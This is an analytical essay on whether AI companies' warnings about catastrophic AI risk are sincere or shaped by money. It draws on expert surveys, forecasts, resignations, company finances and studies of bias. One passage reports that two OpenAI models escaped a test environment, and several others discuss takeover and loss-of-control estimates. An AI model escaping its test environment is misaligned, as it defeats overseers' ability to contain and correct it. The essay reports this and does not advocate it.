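Some researchers object to the survey questions. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in one of Grace's surveys. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

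In a British survey, by contrast, only 3 percent of AI researchers named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, while 11 percent named malicious use, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Both results can be right, since a researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But Altman and Amodei told the Security Council about loss of control and a risk to humanity as a whole, and most of the British respondents would probably have chosen another subject. The laboratories' estimates of the danger look fairly ordinary beside these surveys, but their choice of which danger to emphasize seems less typical.

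Neither survey isolates people without a financial stake, since company researchers publish at the same conferences and many academics take company money. Results split by employer would be more useful than the totals.

### What professional forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, are about as disinterested as any group on this subject, though they know less about AI. In 2025 the institute described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. It asked the experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario had come closest to what happened. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports an average answer of 23 percent. The institute first presented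 that figure as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a reader complained.

Anthropic made a bolder prediction the same year, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or 2027. The experts were asked about "rapid progress", which isn't an identical description, but the average expert expected fewer than a quarter of the panel to report it even by 2030. If commercial interest inflates any of the laboratories' claims, those about the speed of progress are likely candidates, because investors pay for fast progress.

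The institute's earlier forecasting tournament, which ended a month before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, asked about extinction itself. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing it by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. These figures are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that outsiders are just as worried as the laboratories. But people with no stake can be wrong too, and these forecasters badly underestimated AI. The superforecasters expected it to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and it did so in 2025.

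### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began campaigning about them the same year. LeCun, who isn't worried, ran AI research at Meta for years and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander points out that LeCun is therefore the one with the most money at stake.

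LeCun dismissed fears that AI would cause human extinction years before he founded his company, so the company can't have caused his view. The same defence applies to the people he disagrees with.

| Person | Position | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor; also runs a nonprofit | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | 46% |
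| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% |
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Runs SpaceX, which includes xAI | 10–30% |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% within ten years |
| Yann LeCun | Runs an AI company; formerly at Meta | Under 0.01% |

Most of these figures come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which took them partly from Wikipedia and from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Such lists favour famous people with dramatic opinions. The estimates also concern different events. Christiano's 46 percent is the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for an AI takeover, given at the same time, was 22 percent.

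If Amodei and Musk were exaggerating to make money, their estimates should be higher than those of comparable people who don't profit. Their estimates are close to Hinton's and Bengio's, and well below Christiano's and Kokotajlo's. The table is too small and too selective to prove much, but it doesn't support the idea that owning a laboratory raises a person's estimate.

### People who gave up money to leave

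When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Alexander reports that the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares, which by Kokotajlo's own account was most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists exposed it, but he could not have known it would when he refused. His refusal was a costly signal because he had no product to sell and could not expect to earn the $2 million back by being believed.

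Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares but doesn't give a figure. Employees who leave normally keep the shares they have already earned and lose those they would have earned by staying, so the amount depends on a contract that outsiders haven't seen. In a message reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon writes "This is not a marketing stunt" and adds that executives often soften their language in the press to "sound sensible". He heard executives talk in private, and his testimony supports the accusation that companies understate danger.

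Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week or so. If people who quit can count on that, they sacrifice less than it seems. Jan Leike complained in May 2024 that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left at about the same time and founded a company that investors valued at $32 billion within a year. Both may have been sincere, but both still had a financial stake in an AI company.

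Former employees who speak publicly are also a skewed sample. An engineer who resigns because she thinks the danger is overblown has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it. So several dozen former employees voicing alarm doesn't show what share of all former employees are alarmed.

Publicity doesn't settle the matter either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's very similar post had 6.1 million. He attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centers that year. He also explains that people often adopt a belief because they keep hearing it, which can spread true and false warnings equally easily.

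The reaction inside Anthropic may be more informative. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. He said this two months before a share sale, when an employee with a financial stake had a strong reason not to. Paul Christiano also spoke up, saying he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

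By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Lichtenberg writes that the letter followed the reported escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment.

The letter shows that the worry goes well beyond a few executives, and most engineers don't write their company's marketing. But signing a letter that your bosses have signed carries little risk. The signatories also own shares, and their employers could save billions of dollars in training costs if every laboratory slowed down. So the letter is much weaker evidence of sincerity than one resignation by someone who loses money by leaving.

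### What the leaders said before they had companies

In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Alexander points out that Amodei didn't work in technology at the time, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Amodei can't have shaped his opinions then to suit either company. The discussion shows that he took the subject seriously, but not that he thought the danger was likely.

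Amodei's statements from 2017 are more useful, because they deal with policy as well as danger. He was then an employee of OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety, and that he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected it but hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. According to a *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

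The coalition sounds a lot like the pacing proposal of September 2026. Amodei apparently wanted rival laboratories to coordinate nine years before he asked the government to let them, when he owned no laboratory that could profit. That makes it hard to believe that he invented the idea to protect Anthropic's market share, though commercial interests may still have influenced the current version, since its details are new.

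Altman's record is less clear. He wrote a blog post about the threat from superhuman AI in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched. But only three months after the post, he proposed a laboratory in an email to Musk that later came out in their lawsuit. He wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that somebody other than Google should get there first. He may have proposed the laboratory because he was frightened, or the warning may have been part of his pitch from the beginning.

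### Alexander's argument and the replies to it

Alexander says it is "clearly false" that AI companies warn about AI's dangers to inflate share prices, distract the public or capture regulators. He argues that experts outside the companies are as concerned as those inside, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's argument is very strong against the claim that the executives invented the danger for profit. Some of the laboratories' harshest critics accept that part of his argument. Karpf, for example, writes that the insiders believe what they say. The economist Cowen (2026) writes in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that people should believe the chief executives when they claim altruistic motives. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, but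 readers can check most of his evidence.

His claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" is less convincing, given the superforecasters' figures. A person who sincerely fears AI may also choose examples that flatter her company or favour a remedy that suits it, and evidence that she isn't lying doesn't rule out either.

One reply is that worried people founded these companies. Commenters under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complained in March 2023 that the leaders of the race were all AI safety companies, and one wanted the safety movement to set aside its "all-too-close ties" to the industry. This explains why the companies' leaders were worried before they became rich, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If only one AI researcher in ten is worried enough to start a safety-minded laboratory, and the heads of such laboratories all come from that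 tenth, their agreement doesn't show what the other nine-tenths think.

Money can still influence what the public hears without changing anybody's mind. Investors choose which founders to back. If they prefer founders who describe AI as enormously powerful, the public will hear mostly from people who believe that. Each of them would say the same thing without owning shares, but the public would still get a distorted impression of expert opinion.

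Other critics say the outsiders' views aren't really independent of the laboratories' views. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) cites the philosopher Émile Torres, who calls the dispute between the laboratories and their most pessimistic critics a "narcissism of small differences" because both sides share philosophical assumptions. Karpf says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, and he compares the group to Scientology.

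There are financial links too. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has also given money to many safety organizations, including the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025. Christiano has professional ties to the people whose warnings he supports. He has written papers with Amodei and, after leaving OpenAI, served as one of Anthropic's trustees.

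Such connections make a second warning weaker evidence. The reader who first put the chance that the danger was real at 10 percent raised it to 31 percent after a warning that was four times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not. A second warning of the same quality from an independent witness would raise her estimate to 64 percent, but if the second witness got his opinion from the first, it should stay at 31 percent.

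Ties of this kind make the outsiders less independent, but they don't give them a financial reason to exaggerate. The criticism also fits some outsiders much better than others. Hinton spent decades working on neural networks in university departments and came late to AI risk, and most of the 1,580 respondents to Grace's survey are probably not Rationalists.

The strongest reply to Alexander accepts nearly all of his argument but holds that sincere fear of AI doesn't make a policy proposal disinterested. Cowen thinks that each chief executive honestly believes the world would be safest if his own company won, and that they worry more about losing the race than about safety. He advises people to watch their spending on computing power, which was still rising in September while the executives talked about slowing down. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues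 that large companies don't need to capture AI rules when they are the "father of the regulations".

Outsiders who share the companies' warnings do not necessarily support their remedies. Hinton and Bengio both backed SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is some independent support for a slowdown, but not for an antitrust exemption, a ban on Chinese models or the cancellation of state laws, which are the requests that would make the laboratories money.

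### How money affects sincere judgment

Early statements show what people believed before they had a financial stake, but not how they have interpreted new evidence since. Psychologists have measured how quickly a stake can affect the way people interpret evidence.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a motorcycle accident. One student played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted how much a judge would award, up to $100,000, and earned a bonus for being close. Despite the bonus, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When students read the file before they learned which side they were on, the gap shrank to about $7,000.

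That result suggests that Amodei's financial interests have had little effect on his general belief that AI is dangerous, because he formed it before he had any. They could have had more effect on his judgments that Claude Mythos Preview justified a power to block releases and that laboratories need an antitrust exemption, because he made those after he had a stake. The same goes for Altman's judgment in 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous. The students had only a few dollars at stake and an hour to get attached to their roles, so the bias could be larger in a founder, though a founder also has far more time and information to correct it.

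The best evidence from professional life comes from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry funding. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 27 percent more often, so if 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. They also reached favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. The sponsored studies weren't obviously worse by the usual measures of quality, and they did slightly better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

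Some of that difference doesn't come from researchers' judgment, since a company can pick a weak competing drug for the comparison or pay only for studies it expects to go well. But Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than those of other studies did. The data are fixed in that comparison, so the mismatch comes from how the researchers describe them.

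Funding from drug companies biases findings in favour of the product. If AI companies resemble them, the bias should appear mainly as a tendency to find their own models safe when they test them. Anthropic's inflated severity ratings for the flaws that Mythos found also fit this pattern, because they made the product look more useful. The comparison gives little reason to expect companies to exaggerate dangers that would put customers off.

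### Setting the warnings beside the money

If financial interest drives what a laboratory says, its statements should change when its finances do. The table lists the main warnings and requests of OpenAI and Anthropic alongside their revenue and fundraising.

| Year | OpenAI's finances | OpenAI's warnings and requests | Anthropic's finances | Anthropic's warnings and requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
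| 2019 | No product in February; $1 billion from Microsoft in July | Withheld GPT-2; suggested that governments monitor AI | Not yet founded | None |
| 2023 | Multibillion-dollar Microsoft deal in January | Licences and the extinction statement, both in May | Up to $4 billion from Amazon in September | Extinction statement in May; secure chip supplies in July |
| 2024 | $6.6 billion round in October | Opposed SB 1047 in August | $4 billion more from Amazon in November | Broadly supported SB 1047 in August |
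| 2025 | $40 billion round in March | Relief from state laws in March; no prior approval in May | $13 billion round in September; $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter | Tighter chip controls in March; SB 53 in September |
| 2026 | Flat revenue in the autumn; trouble completing a $20 billion round | Tests that can't block a release in June; "lose control" speech in September | $17.0 billion revenue in the third quarter; $81 billion share sale in November | Power to block releases in June; joint slowdown in September; training delay in November |

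OpenAI asked for less regulation as it grew between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic asked for more as it grew between 2024 and 2026, so no single rule about revenue fits both. A critic could say that OpenAI was protecting its sales and Anthropic was marketing its reputation for caution, but this gives each company a separate explanation, so the two cases don't test the critic's theory.

OpenAI's Sam Altman also warned as strongly in 2026 as in 2023, but he asked for much weaker regulation. The change that mattered commercially was in his requests, and anyone who counted only speeches would miss it.

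On May 30, 2023, people with and without a financial stake in AI signed the same sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls reducing that risk "a global priority", and its signatories included the professors Hinton and Bengio as well as the executives Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Whatever prompted the executives to speak that spring also affected professors, and the release of GPT-4 in March is a likely cause.

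AI companies raise money so often that most of their statements will fall close to a deal by chance. If a company raises money every six months, two thirds of randomly timed warnings will come within two months before or after a deal. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 six days after announcing its $13 billion round, but California's legislature was also about to end its session, which offers another explanation for the timing.

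Anthropic's training delay is a better case, because the company announced it after the share sale. But it is one event, and Anthropic still wants a high share price.

No study seems to have systematically compared the statements of people with and without a financial stake. A sound study would collect every public statement from a fixed list of speakers and hide the names and dates from the people scoring them. The scorers would rate the strength of each warning separately from the cost of the rule the speaker wanted. The researchers would have to date each funding round from when the company began planning it, since the announcement comes months later, and they would need court records or filings to find that date.

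They would also need a comparison group, because frightening new models attract investors and alarm researchers at the same time. Suppose executives' warnings rose from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale in the months before a share sale, while warnings from academics who study the same models rose from 5 to 6.5. Only the extra half point could be due to the sale. Scores from outside tests, such as the British institute's hacking exercises, would help separate the effect of a more capable model from the effect of money.

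Ideally, researchers would study changes in people's finances that are unrelated to how dangerous AI is. For example, employees' shares vest on dates set years in advance. If an engineer's public statements about risk changed once her shares had vested and she could no longer lose them, while the statements of colleagues still waiting for theirs stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that her financial stake had influenced what she said.
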